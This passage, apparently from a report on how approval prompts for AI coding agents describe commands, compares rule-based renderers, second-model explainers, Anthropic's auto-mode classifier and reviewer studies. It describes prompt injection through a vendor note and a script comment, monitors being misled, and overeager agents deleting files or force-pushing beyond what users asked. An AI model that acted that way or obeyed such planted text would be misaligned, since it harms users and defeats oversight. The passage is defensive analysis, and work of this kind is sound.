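1. The reviewer sees a description that a trusted program computed from the action itself, not from the agent's account of it.
2. The description includes the facts that matter for security: where the action sends data, whether it runs downloaded code, reads credentials, destroys something irreversibly, gains extra privileges or writes outside the project's workspace. Encoding or disguising the command doesn't hide these facts.
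3. The description and the reviewer's answer travel over a channel that the agent can't draw on, cover up or answer.
4. No other action can run under the approval.

The requirement to include every relevant fact can't be met, because no program can classify every possible action. Weng's standard example is a compiled program that the analyzer, the code that extracts facts from the action, can't read. The paper therefore weakens the requirement. The analyzer must report every relevant fact it can reliably extract, and the client must apply the label "uninspectable" or "high-risk" to any action it can't classify. The other three conditions stay the same. The goal is for the screen to show either the relevant fact or a warning before the user approves any security-relevant action.

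This weaker version rules out false reassurance but doesn't require the descriptions to be useful. An analyzer that recognized no commands would satisfy it by labeling everything uninspectable. Judging a real analyzer therefore also requires knowing how often it produces a more specific description.

### From the call to the text

In Weng's design, a program called a mediator stands between the agent and everything the agent can affect. It handles a shell command as follows:

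1. It intercepts the command on its way to execution.
2. It removes padding and decodes any disguised parts.
3. It extracts the security-relevant facts.
4. If the command runs a local script, it reads the script and extracts facts from that too.
5. It writes a description from these facts and shows the agent's own words only as labeled, untrusted text.
6. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the approved action and refuses to run anything with a different one.

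In one example, the agent describes an encoded command as "Apply the recommended editor settings". The mediator decodes it, warns that it runs code fetched from the network, names the server and shows the actual command.

Reading scripts helps with commands like `python3 setup.py`, which don't show what they will do. The analyzer clears a script only if its contents stay within a limited set of operations. If the script starts other programs, uses the network or constructs new code as it runs, the description either states the danger or labels the script uninspectable. The analyzer also flags the command if it can't find the script.

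The mediator also tracks where files came from. It analyzes a script when the agent writes it and reuses the result when the agent runs it. If the agent downloads a file and then runs it, the mediator states in the description that the command executes code from the network. The mediator treats programs that the agent builds locally as inspectable, but Weng acknowledges that the prototype trusts the build tool without checking all the outside packages it brings in. The malicious package in the earlier example, which acts during `cargo build`, could therefore get through.

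Weng implemented the analysis, the descriptions and the hash check in about 500 lines of Python. The prototype assumes, but doesn't implement, an operating system that routes every action through the mediator and a channel that the agent can't tamper with. If an agent found another way to run commands, the reviewer would see accurate descriptions of only some of its actions. The prototype ran against a simple stand-in for a compromised agent, not a commercial product.

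A company that makes its own agent could satisfy the first assumption more easily. Weng designed the mediator for outsiders who can't modify the agent's client, but the client's developers already control the code that executes each tool call and could put the renderer there. They would still need to use the operating system to control what a command does once it has started.

### Two tests

Weng first tested the analyzer on a public catalog of ways to misuse ordinary Unix tools, whose entries expanded into 1,330 concrete commands involving 478 programs. The second test used tldr-pages, a community collection of normal example commands, with 28,798 examples from 6,503 tools. A typical page, the one for *git clean*, has six examples, including one that only shows which files git would delete.

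| Result | Documented misuses | Normal examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specific warning | 405 (30.5%) | About 8.9% |
| Labeled uninspectable | 792 (59.5%) | 87.0% |
| Passed without a prompt | 133 (10.0%) | 4.1% |

On the misuses, the prototype did fairly well at deciding when to ask a person, prompting for about 90% of them. It did much worse at explaining the commands. It could name a danger for about 30% of the misuses, and for about 60% it could only report that it couldn't interpret the command. The 30% is generous, because a command counted if its description contained one relevant fact, even if the description left out other things the command did.

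The label "uninspectable" was also more common on normal commands than on misuses, so a reviewer who saw it would have no extra reason to suspect an attack and would have only the raw command to judge by. A specific warning was more informative because it appeared more than three times as often on misuses as on normal commands.

These comparisons are rough because the two collections cover different tools. Misuses were more likely than normal examples to pass without a prompt, probably because the misuse catalog concentrates on standard programs that the analyzer treats as safe. The normal examples include thousands of tools that most developers never use, and a rare command counts as much as one that an agent runs all day. The 87.0% therefore doesn't estimate how often a developer would see the label. The rate in daily work could be much lower with rules for the few dozen commands that an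 agent uses most.

Some of the 133 silent passes matter little. According to Weng, 85 wrote to scratch folders that the analyzer doesn't count as outside the workspace, 19 wrote project files that could do harm only if a later step used them, and 8 were basic operations such as creating a folder. The other 21 were plain misses. However, the silent-pass rate was 15.0% before Weng added rules for more kinds of risky writes and credential reads. If the earlier results guided those additions, the prototype would probably do somewhat worse on new misuses.

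The prototype scored far better on 22 malicious cases that Weng wrote alongside the analyzer. It fully explained 17, flagged the other five and let none pass silently. It also gave no false alarms on ten harmless workflows and refused all three attempts to swap in a different action after approval. Weng warns against relying on this set, because an earlier version also had no silent passes on its own cases but missed common misuses. The prototype fully explained 77% of Weng's cases but only 30% of other people's, so its results depend heavily on the choice of cases.

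All of these results come from a single author, Weng, evaluating their own design without human participants. Weng scored the output by program and deliberately did not test whether reviewers would understand it. The tests show what the analyzer can detect, but not whether its descriptions improve anyone's decisions.

### The list of trusted tools

The analyzer's list of trusted tools accounts for much of both results. The analyzer lets a command pass without a prompt only if the tool is on the list and no rule detects a danger. All 133 silent passes involved listed tools. Among the normal examples, Weng attributes 83.4% of the labeling purely to tools that weren't on the list.

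Adding a tool to the list therefore spares users many pointless prompts, but also lets through any misuse of that tool that the rules don't recognize. With an empty list, nothing would pass silently, but the client would ask about practically every command. Weng concludes that any program that only examines commands before they run must trade missed misuse against pointless prompts. More detailed rules can improve the balance, as the fall from 15.0% to 10.0% shows, but someone has to keep writing them as tools and attacks change.

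The trade-off is less severe for a client that uses the renderer only to write descriptions. In Weng's design, the list also determines whether the user sees a prompt, so a command whose danger is missed runs unseen. If the client's permission rules already require a prompt, a missed danger leaves the description without a warning, but the raw command can still appear below it. That failure is smaller, though the bland description may discourage the reviewer from reading further. Labeling a command "uninspectable" adds no prompts in such a client. But the label doesn't help a person who can't read the command, and people who see it constantly will probably learn to ignore it.

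A client could make that label more useful by also explaining the flags, as Explainshell does. The reviewer would then learn what the parts of the command mean, even if no rule had classified their combined effect.

Fixed rules can also be wrong. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists two such repairs in version 2.1.326. Claude Code had described some commands that delete or overwrite files, including `find -delete`, as searches or reads. Its permission prompt had also shown a "Dangerous rm operation" warning for some commands that didn't contain `rm`. Fixed rules seem to have produced both texts. `find` normally searches for files, so a rule based on the program's name will misdescribe it when a flag makes it delete them. Such errors affect everyone who runs the same command, but that consistency also makes them easy to reproduce and repair.

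### Emails and payments

Rules work better when the call has named fields. The developer of an email tool, for instance, knows in advance what each field means, so a template can produce "Send an email to 3 people, 1 of them outside your organization" without any interpretation. Payments are simpler still because fewer fields matter.

A shell command is a single string in which the meaning of each part depends on the rest. In `git clean`, `-x` includes ignored files in the deletion, while in `tar` it extracts files from an archive. A command can also contain other commands, or run code from a file it refers to only by name.

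Lecture slides from UT Austin show what a well-structured call looks like. The agent proposes to publish a makeup quiz, and the call lists the course, the quiz, one student's number, the opening and closing times, and the conditions that the student has made no attempts and the quiz isn't yet published. A renderer could turn this into "Publish quiz 9912 to one student, open October 14 from 5:40 to 6:30 p.m." and look up the student's name in the school's records. The call also includes a hash of the questions, which lets the client detect later changes to them. A reviewer can't read the questions from a hash, so the prompt would have to show them separately.

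Kodathala and colleagues build their approval card from structured calls this way and put the agent's text in a box marked untrusted. They also require that two different actions never produce the same card, which "Remove build artifacts" would fail. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) likewise recommends showing the tool and recipient as a monitor recorded them.

Structured calls don't remove every difficulty. An address such as `team@example.com` may reach five people today and fifty tomorrow. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this "stale consent", where the same approved call has a different effect because an alias, a default value or the underlying data has changed. The renderer would have to look up the list's current members, and the client would have to ask for approval again if the membership changed before the email was sent. The body of an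 email is free text. A renderer that follows fixed rules can display all of it but can't reliably point out to the reviewer that the third paragraph reveals a confidential price.

### Describing `git clean -fdx` by rule

Shell commands with a small set of well-documented options lie somewhere in between. A renderer for `git clean -fdx` could split the command into the program `git`, the subcommand `clean` and the flags `-f`, `-d` and `-x`. It would then look up each flag's effect in a table a developer had prepared from Git's manual, and note the folder where the command would run.

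The flags are enough for a general description, but the reviewer mainly needs to know which files are at risk. The client can find out by running the preview command, `git clean -ndx`. A short list of sensitive names would let it put `.env` first. The prompt might then read:

> Deletes files in `~/shop` that git doesn't track, including files that `.gitignore` covers. Git can't restore them.
>
> Would remove: `.env`, `build/`, `node_modules/`, `notes.py`
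>
> Agent's explanation (not checked): "Remove build artifacts"

No language model wrote the first two parts, and together they contain the information that the agent's description left out. The user can see that both `.env` and the new file `notes.py` will disappear. The client should repeat the listing just before it runs the command, in case somebody has added a file since.

The result depends on how carefully the developer writes the rules. A rule that copied Git's manual would say that `-x` "allows removing all untracked files, including build products", which a hurried reader could take much as they would take the agent's description. The manual's entry for `-X`, which deletes only ignored files, would be a worse source. It suggests using the flag to rebuild from scratch while keeping "manually created files", yet developers normally create `.env` by hand, and `-X` deletes it if Git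 ignores it. Neither passage is meant as a safety warning, so the developer has to decide which consequences a reviewer needs to know.

Even a carefully written description can need exceptions. For example, saying that `git clean -fdx` deletes every untracked file is slightly wrong, because git skips untracked folders that are themselves git repositories unless the command contains a second `-f`. The listing of files to be deleted accounts for such exceptions because git itself determines what it would remove.

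Many commands have no preview option. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which removes old build products and builds again. The project's files define both steps, so the same command can have different effects in two workspaces. A renderer that used only the command text would give the same description in both workspaces.

The paper proposes CAPER, a system that runs each shell command once in a snapshot of the agent's container, records the requests it makes to the operating system, and bases the approval decision on what happened. In the paper's tests, approvers relying on text blocked dangerous commands and their harmless counterparts alike. Relying on predicted effects reduced the harm but not the needless blocking, while relying on observed effects reduced both. A renderer could also use CAPER's record to show a person which files a command changed.

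Restoring the snapshot after a trial run brings back deleted files, but it can't recall an email or undo a change on someone else's server. If the client cuts off the network to prevent these effects, the trial may behave differently from the real run.

### Effects without purposes

A renderer can describe only what an action does, because the call doesn't contain the agent's purpose. Without knowing that purpose, the reviewer may not realize that a narrower command than `git clean -fdx` would be enough.

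A computed description leaves out more of what the reviewer needs when the main question is whether the user asked for the action. In Anthropic's example of the agent told to "clean up old branches", a renderer could correctly state that the command deletes 14 branches on the remote server, but not whether the user wanted that. The client could print the user's request, without interpreting it, next to the description and let the reviewer compare the two.

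Weng's design lets the agent state the missing purpose in its labeled text. This division of labor is sensible, but the label only warns the reviewer that the stated purpose may be false.

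## The case for a second model as explainer

Weng's analyzer labeled about 60% of documented misuses "uninspectable", and lowering that share would take many more hand-written rules. A language model can try to describe any command, including one for a tool that no rule covers, because its training text includes manuals, scripts and forum answers about thousands of programs. Supporters of a second-model explainer want the client to send the call to a separately run model and show the reviewer what that model writes. The second model didn't choose the action, and it needn't have read the file or web page that misled the agent.

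A model can also explain why a command matters. *RACONTEUR* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Windows command that calls the function `KRShowKeyMgr` in the file `keymgr.dll`. That description is accurate but useless to most reviewers, who need to know, according to the paper, that attackers use the command to export stored Windows credentials. A programmer could write a rule for this, but only after learning what the function is for.

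If the explainer also reads the user's request, it can compare that request with the proposed action. In the "clean up old branches" example, it could flag that the user never said whether they meant the remote branches.

### RACONTEUR, an early test

Deng and colleagues built RACONTEUR for security analysts. Intrusion detection software flags suspicious commands on a company's machines, and an analyst has to work out which ones are attacks. This can be difficult because a harmless command can look much like an attack. The paper compares a health check with a "reverse shell", a command that gives an attacker remote control of the machine. Both open a network connection in the same way.

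The system has three parts. A retriever finds passages about the command in the available documentation. A language model uses the command and these passages to write a step-by-step explanation with a summary. A matching program then compares the summary with the entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attack techniques, and names the closest technique.

RACONTEUR's language model was ChatGLM2-6B, a small open model with 6 billion parameters, which the researchers trained further on 90% of a dataset of 254,000 command explanations. The malicious commands came from two libraries of attack tests and a reverse shell generator, and the benign ones from two public code collections. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the reference answers from each command's documentation and description. The researchers compared RACONTEUR with GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and the original ChatGLM2-6B.

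Much of the comparison measured how closely an explanation's wording matched a reference answer. RACONTEUR led by a wide margin, but it had an advantage because the reference answers came from the same process as its training examples. Its lead was smaller on 200 examples that four computer science researchers had checked and refined.

A more informative test gave each explanation to GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had to decide whether the command was malicious.

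| Author of the explanation | Accuracy | Malicious commands caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACONTEUR | 81.8% | 79.2% | 83.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 72.8% | 62.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4 | 70.8% | 59.8% | 76.7% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 66.7% | 47.1% | 77.6% |

Even with RACONTEUR's explanations, GPT-3.5-Turbo missed about one malicious command in five. The figures also imply that about half of the test commands were malicious and that about 16% of the benign ones raised an alarm. Harmful calls are much rarer among an agent's requests. If one call in a hundred were harmful and these rates held, only about one alarm in twenty would be correct. Some of the errors may come from GPT-3.5-Turbo rather than the explanations, since a person might have drawn a better conclusion from the same text.

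The researchers also asked 52 computer science students to rate explanations of 20 malicious and 20 benign commands. The students scored each explanation on how much it helped them understand the command and judge whether it was malicious, and on how well it agreed with a reference answer. RACONTEUR got the highest scores on the malicious commands, while GPT-4 scored slightly higher for detail and correctness on the benign ones. When choosing between pairs of explanations, the students preferred RACONTEUR's and said they valued a clear structure and explicit warnings. But the study didn't measure whether they recognized more malicious commands with an explanation than without one, and people can rate a fluent explanation highly even when it is wrong.

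These results are mostly of historical interest because the models compared are several generations old. There seems to be no published measurement from 2025 or 2026 of how accurately current models explain commands. Current models very probably do better on common tools, but it is harder to guess how much they have improved on disguised commands or on tools used only inside one company.

### What makes an explainer independent

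A separately run model can still repeat the agent's mistakes. Its independence depends on which model writes the description, what that model reads, and who can influence what it reads.

An explainer that uses the same model as the agent is likely to misread the same commands, and one that reads the agent's reasoning may simply paraphrase it. Anyone who can put text in front of the explainer can also try to manipulate it, just as they might have manipulated the agent.

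Two Claude Code features are separate from the agent but not independent of it. According to Anthropic, the `/btw` command answers a side question about the current work, and an optional add-on called "You should know" looks for things the user may have missed, such as a trade-off the agent made without mentioning it. Both run as separate requests without access to tools, but they read the whole conversation, including tool output, and "You should know" uses the same model as the session. They would therefore also read any planted instruction that had misled the agent. They could catch a careless omission but offer little protection if the agent has been manipulated, and Anthropic didn't design either of them to explain approval prompts.

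Claude Code's closest equivalent to a second-model explainer was the Ctrl+E shortcut, which Anthropic offered on Bash and PowerShell prompts. *Claude Code v2.1.252 to v2.1.258 Key Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) dates the shortcut's removal to September 1, 2026, and gives no reason.

Auto mode, in which a classifier model replaces the human reviewer, is more independent of the agent, though it produces verdicts rather than explanations. The classifier usually runs on Claude Sonnet 5, according to Anthropic's guide to permission modes. If that model isn't available, Claude Code generally uses the session's own model, so the agent and the classifier can be the same model. The reliable difference between them is their input.

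| Text or verdict | Model | What it reads | Who can influence what it reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's explanation | The agent's | The whole conversation | Anyone whose text the agent has read |
| "You should know" note | The agent's, in a separate request | The whole conversation | Anyone whose text the agent has read |
| Auto mode verdict | Usually Claude Sonnet 5 | The user's messages, most calls and project instructions | The user, the agent and anyone who edits those instructions |
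| RACONTEUR's explanation | A retrained ChatGLM2-6B | The command and documentation about it | Whoever wrote the command or the documentation |

### What the second model should read

Before the auto mode classifier reads a session, the client removes the agent's prose, the descriptions attached to its calls, and the output of its tools, leaving only the user's messages and the executable part of each call. Anthropic removes the prose so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and removes the tool output because planted instructions usually arrive there.

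Anthropic also tested other inputs on real cases where an agent went further than the user wanted. The classifier did worse when it also read the agent's messages and the tool output. Anthropic attributes this to a shorter record being easier to read and leaving less room for the agent's framing. When the classifier read only the calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

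Anthropic doesn't give figures for these comparisons. It also added the agent's messages and the tool output at the same time, so the result doesn't show which of them made the second model's judgment worse. But it suggests that more context doesn't necessarily improve that judgment, and that the agent's own account may harm it. An explainer that read the account could easily restate it, and the reviewer would then mistake the restatement for a second opinion.

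*CARE (2026)* restricts the inputs even further. It screens each shell command on its own before it runs, decides whether to allow it, warn about it or deny it, and produces a trace explaining the decision. It starts with fixed checks and passes on only the uncertain cases for a final judgment. A misleading conversation can't affect a program that reads only the command. But a command like `python3 cleanup.py` doesn't show what is in a script that the agent wrote two steps earlier.

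Leaving out tool output has a drawback too. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, Anthropic's classifier can't determine whether the agent got the name from a query or made it up. An explainer with the same inputs could write "Cancels job abc123" but couldn't identify the job's owner.

When an agent delegates part of a task to a subagent, the agent's instructions can appear in the subagent's record as the user's message. Everything the first agent asked for then looks as if the user had authorized it. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task when the agent delegates it. An explainer for a subagent's calls would need the human user's original request.

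Anthropic has since expanded the classifier's input to include `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions for the agent that anyone with permission to edit the project can change. Claude Code also runs `git status` before commands that would discard uncommitted work and reports to the classifier whether there is any. This check would help with only part of the `git clean -fdx` example, because `git status` by default lists untracked files such as `notes.py` but not ignored ones such as `.env`. An explainer that relied on it could warn about losing the new source file but not the passwords.

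Anthropic's March 2026 results show how well a classifier model judged calls when it had the original inputs. The classifier's fast first stage answers yes or no, and its slower second stage reconsiders only the flagged calls, reasoning in writing.

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls by Anthropic's staff, wrongly blocked (10,000 calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions by overeager agents, missed (52 cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
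| Synthetic attempts to send out sensitive data, missed (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage can only clear calls that the filter has flagged, so it can reduce false alarms but not misses. Here it cut false alarms from about 850 to about 40, but misses on real cases rose from about 3 to about 9.

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterward, so they leave out any that nobody noticed. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time, and its successor may do better or worse.

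### When the call runs a stored script

An explainer can't describe what a command such as `python3 setup.py` does without reading `setup.py`, which may contain text written by an attacker.

The problem is smaller if the agent wrote the script during the session, because an earlier call then contains the script's text. Anthropic instructs its classifier to evaluate the script itself, even if the command that runs it looks harmless. An explainer could do the same.

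If the script was already in the project, its text isn't in any earlier call. If the agent read the file, the contents are in the tool output that the client removes. An explainer could accurately write "Runs `setup.py`, which I have not read", but a rule-based renderer can produce that too. The explainer could also guess from the filename and write "Installs the project", which would be worse than no explanation because the reviewer would take the guess for a finding.

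Suppose the explainer reads the file, and an attacker has added a comment telling any model that reads it to describe the script as a routine installation. The explainer has no tools, so the attacker can't use it to delete or send anything, but the attacker only needs it to give a false description. The same file may already have hijacked the agent, in which case one comment has compromised both models.

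Anthropic's design tries to stop planted instructions in two ways. A separate check scans incoming text for instructions before the agent reads it. If an attack gets past the scan, it must still steer the agent into a call that a classifier judges to be safe and wanted, and the classifier never reads the planted text. An explainer that reads the file containing that text lacks the second protection.

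Letting the explainer read only the call, and never open a file, limits what an attacker can tell it. The explainer still isn't completely safe, because a manipulated agent may have written the call. A shell command can contain the comment `# removes temporary files only`, and a filename can carry a message too.

The client could partly address this by removing comments from a script before the model reads it, though misleading names and text strings would remain. It could also have ordinary code extract facts from the file, as Weng's analyzer does, and let the model turn them into a sentence.

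The `git status` check works on this principle, because it shows the classifier whether uncommitted work exists without showing the work itself. But even a simple fact like this can be wrong, as Anthropic's changelog shows. Until August 19, 2026, the check could report no uncommitted work if a repository setting hid untracked files.

The client can also request a clearer call from the agent. Auto mode blocks `rm -rf "$VAR"` if the classifier can't find where the variable got its value, because the deletion target is then unknown. The block clears once the agent writes out the actual path or the user names it. An explainer could likewise send `bash cleanup.sh` back with a request that the agent issue the script's commands directly, though this is practical only for short scripts.

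For most users, letting the explainer read the file is probably worth the risk. Among the incident reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, wrong actions by the model were about six times as common as prompt injection, and an explainer that reads the file can catch an honest mistake. The client should still show any facts that code has extracted, and show them separately from the model's description, so that a comment in the file can't hide them.

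### Shared errors, confident errors and delay

Two models may make the same mistake because they learn from much of the same text. Both might describe `git clean -fdx` as a routine cleanup, for example. Suppose the agent and the explainer each misdescribe 2% of commands. Both will be wrong on one command in 2,500 if their errors are unrelated, but on one in 50 if they always fail on the same commands. In that second case, the explainer's description will never expose an error in the agent's. The real overlap is presumably somewhere in between, and using a model from another developer might reduce it. When the two descriptions disagree, the reviewer knows that at least one needs checking.

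A model can also be wrong without any sign of doubt. Deng and colleagues warn that general-purpose models give mistaken or invented explanations of complicated and unfamiliar commands. A company's private tools are especially risky because they are absent from the model's training data, and the model may confuse them with public tools of the same name. RACONTEUR's retriever was meant to help with this. During training, the researchers replaced tool names with random strings in both the command and the documentation, so that the system had to rely on the documentation rather than prior knowledge.

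A rule-based renderer can flag a tool it doesn't recognize, whereas a language model may produce a plausible sentence that a reviewer who needs the explanation will have trouble noticing is a guess. The explainer should therefore mark the parts of a command it couldn't interpret, but Deng and colleagues didn't test how reliably a model can do that.

Each explanation also takes another model request. Anthropic says its classifier's checks add a round trip before the command runs and, on some accounts, count toward the customer's usage. An explainer would have to write whole sentences, while the fast filter outputs only a yes or no. But the explainer would run only when the client was about to ask a person for approval, and that person needs a few seconds to read the prompt anyway. The client could show the raw command at once and add the explanation when it arrived, though an impatient user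 might approve the command first.

Saving money can make an explainer less independent. Claude Code caches the processing it has already done on a conversation. The `/btw` command and "You should know" are relatively cheap because they reuse this cache, which requires reading the same conversation. An independent explainer would have to process its own input from the beginning, although that input could be much shorter.

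Explaining commands only on request would also cut the cost. A Cursor user's post, *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*, proposes a button, with an optional setting to explain every command in a session. But a reviewer who doesn't know that `-x` is dangerous has no reason to press the button. A client could use a cheap filter to decide which calls need an explanation. Anthropic's fast filter flagged 8.5% of ordinary calls and missed few harmful ones, so it would probably be good enough.

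### Could the model simply decide?

A model that can warn a reviewer about losing `.env` could also block the command. Anthropic has moved toward this for ordinary work. On August 26, 2026, it added an option to shell prompts that approves the command and switches the session to auto mode. Six days later it removed the Ctrl+E explanations, though the timing may be a coincidence. From version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode unless the user or an organization has chosen otherwise. When auto mode's classifier blocks a call, it usually gives the agent the name of a rule, such as "[Data Exfiltration]", without a written explanation.

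A classifier doesn't get tired of answering approval prompts, and it examines commands that a busy person would approve without checking. But deciding whether to allow an action requires knowing what the user wanted, while describing the action doesn't.

Anthropic's analysis suggests that the classifier has trouble judging whether the user has consented to an action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but mistook something in the session for consent. The dangers included deletions and force-pushes, which overwrite the history on a remote server. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request), which doesn't authorize a force-push. In another, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but every fix it tried did more harm than good.

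These cases are a good argument for having the model explain and the person decide. The model correctly identified what the command would do, and the user knew what they had meant. The prompt could have said, "This overwrites the branch's history on the server. You asked to clean up the PR." Anthropic didn't test such a prompt, the analysis covers only a handful of misses, and the user would still have had to read the warning. But the misses suggest that a model's descriptions of what a command does may be more reliable than its verdicts.

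Anthropic considers the classifier's 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for users who would otherwise turn off every check, but arguably a step backward for those who carefully review each action. It advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and still gives similar advice about sensitive operations in its current guide. A person who reviews those operations needs to understand them, however well the classifier handles routine ones.

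Claude Code already returns some decisions to the user. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the client goes back to showing approval prompts. Users can also open a list of recently blocked calls and approve one for the agent to retry. Since October 30, 2026, they have been able to approve a call from that list only if they can read the whole call.

These are likely to be among the most disputed calls of the session, so an independent description would be particularly useful for them. The request for that description should omit the classifier's verdict, because a model that knows a call was blocked may describe it in a way that justifies the block.

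## Whether people can judge raw arguments

Any description of a call can be wrong, whoever wrote it, and the reviewer can check it only against the raw arguments. Three sets of results from 2026 give some idea of how well people do this: a small experiment that compared four approval prompts, a much larger experiment by Anthropic, and a browser game. People approved many harmful calls in all three, but it is much less clear whether they couldn't understand the arguments or didn't read them.

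### Four versions of a prompt

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports the only one of the three studies that varied the display. The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each volunteer approved or refused 12 actions proposed by an agent that handled email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. Six of the 12 broke a restriction the user had set. The main measure was the unsafe approval rate, the share of harmful proposals that volunteers approved.

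In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". An instruction planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and ask to send that file to the auditor. The simplest of four approval interfaces gives a short description of the action. The second adds the exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient. The third also shows the user's original restriction and a chronological log of every earlier step. The fourth contains the same facts as the third but connects them by stating above the buttons that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows.

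| Interface | Harmful proposals approved (of 120) | Harmless proposals approved (of 120) | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 | 110 | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 52 | 108 | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and event log added | 39 | 105 | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, linked consequence statement | 29 | 103 | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Reviewers approved 43.3% of unsafe proposals when the screen showed the exact arguments, compared with 55.0% when it didn't. They approved almost as many harmless proposals with the arguments as without them, so they weren't simply refusing more of everything. They also understood more and took about seven seconds longer.

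This is encouraging, but the difference of 11.7 percentage points could be chance. Suppose for the moment that all 240 decisions about harmful proposals were independent of each other. Then:

- Standard error of the difference = √(0.550 × 0.450 / 120 + 0.433 × 0.567 / 120) = 0.064, or 6.4 points
- 95% interval = 11.7 ± 1.96 × 6.4, or roughly −1 to 24 points

The interval just includes zero. The decisions also weren't independent, because each group of 120 came from only 20 people, and a cautious person tends to refuse several proposals. If the correlation between two decisions by the same person were 0.2, the variance would double (1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2) and the margin of error would grow from about 13 points to about 18. The researchers' statistical model accounts for repeated decisions by the same person, but they report its results only for the comparison between the last two interfaces.

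The study may also understate how much exact arguments can help. In each group, 80 of the 120 harmful proposals were like the invoice example, where the file name and the auditor's address were both unremarkable and nobody could recognize the problem without knowing what the agent had done earlier. Exact arguments could therefore expose at most the other 40, and the second interface didn't display the restriction that those 40 broke. If the whole improvement of 14 came from those 40, the arguments made a large difference for the proposals they could expose. But the paper breaks down the results by type of violation only for the last two interfaces, so there's no way to tell whether it did.

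However, these arguments were easy to read. A recipient and a file name are ordinary words in labeled fields, and someone who can judge them may still be unable to judge `git clean -fdx`. The study is therefore good evidence about emails and shared documents but weak evidence about shell commands.

### What context added

The event log and the user's restriction reduced unsafe approvals from 66 to 39, a large enough drop that it probably isn't chance, even with the wider margin of error. But the median decision took more than twice as long as with the short description, and the average score on a standard workload questionnaire rose from 27 to 44.

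Unsafe approvals fell to 29 with the linked consequence statement. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the researchers estimate that the statement lowered the unsafe approval rate by 7.9 points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a fall of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8. So it may have helped a good deal or not at all. Reviewers decided about five seconds faster with it. It made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where each group approved 7 of 30. The researchers suspect that one sentence is too short to explain such a chain.

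Approvals of harmless proposals fell from 110 with the short description to 103 with the consequence statement. That gap could also be chance, but it would matter in practice because most of an agent's requests are harmless. If one request in a hundred were harmful and the study's rates held, out of 10,000 requests, reviewers shown the consequence statement would refuse about 31 more harmful ones and about 580 more harmless ones than reviewers shown the short description.

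The researchers warn that a consequence statement is something new for reviewers to trust, and that a confident but wrong one could make them careless. Every statement in the experiment was correct. In a separate test, the monitor that would have to produce such statements detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for the other six. The researchers want each statement linked to the events behind it, with any gaps marked, and they call for a study with deliberately wrong summaries. They call their analyses exploratory because they hadn't preregistered them.

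### One dangerous command per session

An experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) came closer to normal work, where reviewers don't expect half of their prompts to be harmful. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but no dangerous command ever ran.

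Each tester faced one planted command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Because each made only one such decision, repeated decisions don't affect the margin of error, which is about two points. Anthropic's auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers approved, and allowed six that testers refused. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone.

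Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That looks like habit, since people don't lose the ability to read a command during a session. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic doesn't specify whether it randomized when the planted command appeared.

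Habit formed during the session also can't explain why testers let about 83% of the early commands through. Some testers may already have had the habit from their own work. Others may have been unable to understand the command, or may have understood it and not cared, since none of their own files were at risk in the test environment.

The testers probably had some technical knowledge. Anthropic calls them professional testers, and Willison (2026) reproduces a chart caption that calls them "paid developers" in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement. But Anthropic gives no examples of the planted commands, so outsiders can't judge how hard those commands were to read.

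It is also uncertain whether the testers saw an explanation. The sample prompt in Anthropic's documentation has a description above the command, so they probably saw one on at least some prompts. Anthropic says only that it changed the text of the prompt, which leaves several possibilities for the planted one:

- The original description stayed in place, so a sentence such as "Run the test suite" appeared above a destructive command. The experiment would then have tested whether people notice a false explanation.
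- A new description stated accurately what the dangerous command would do, and most testers approved it anyway.
- The prompt had no description, and testers had only the command to judge by.

The low catch rate would be an argument against explanations in the first case, against relying on prompts at all in the second, and against bare commands in the third. Anthropic didn't compare different displays, so the experiment can't show whether people were unable to read the commands or just didn't read them.

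Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells Claude Code and published the figures when announcing that auto mode would become the default. An outside vendor recorded the decisions, though, and 13.6% is so low that a modest bias wouldn't change the overall conclusion. The comparison with the classifier is less reliable, because Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the people or the classifier refused in this experiment. Willison finds it easy to believe that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

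### Approval rates in daily use

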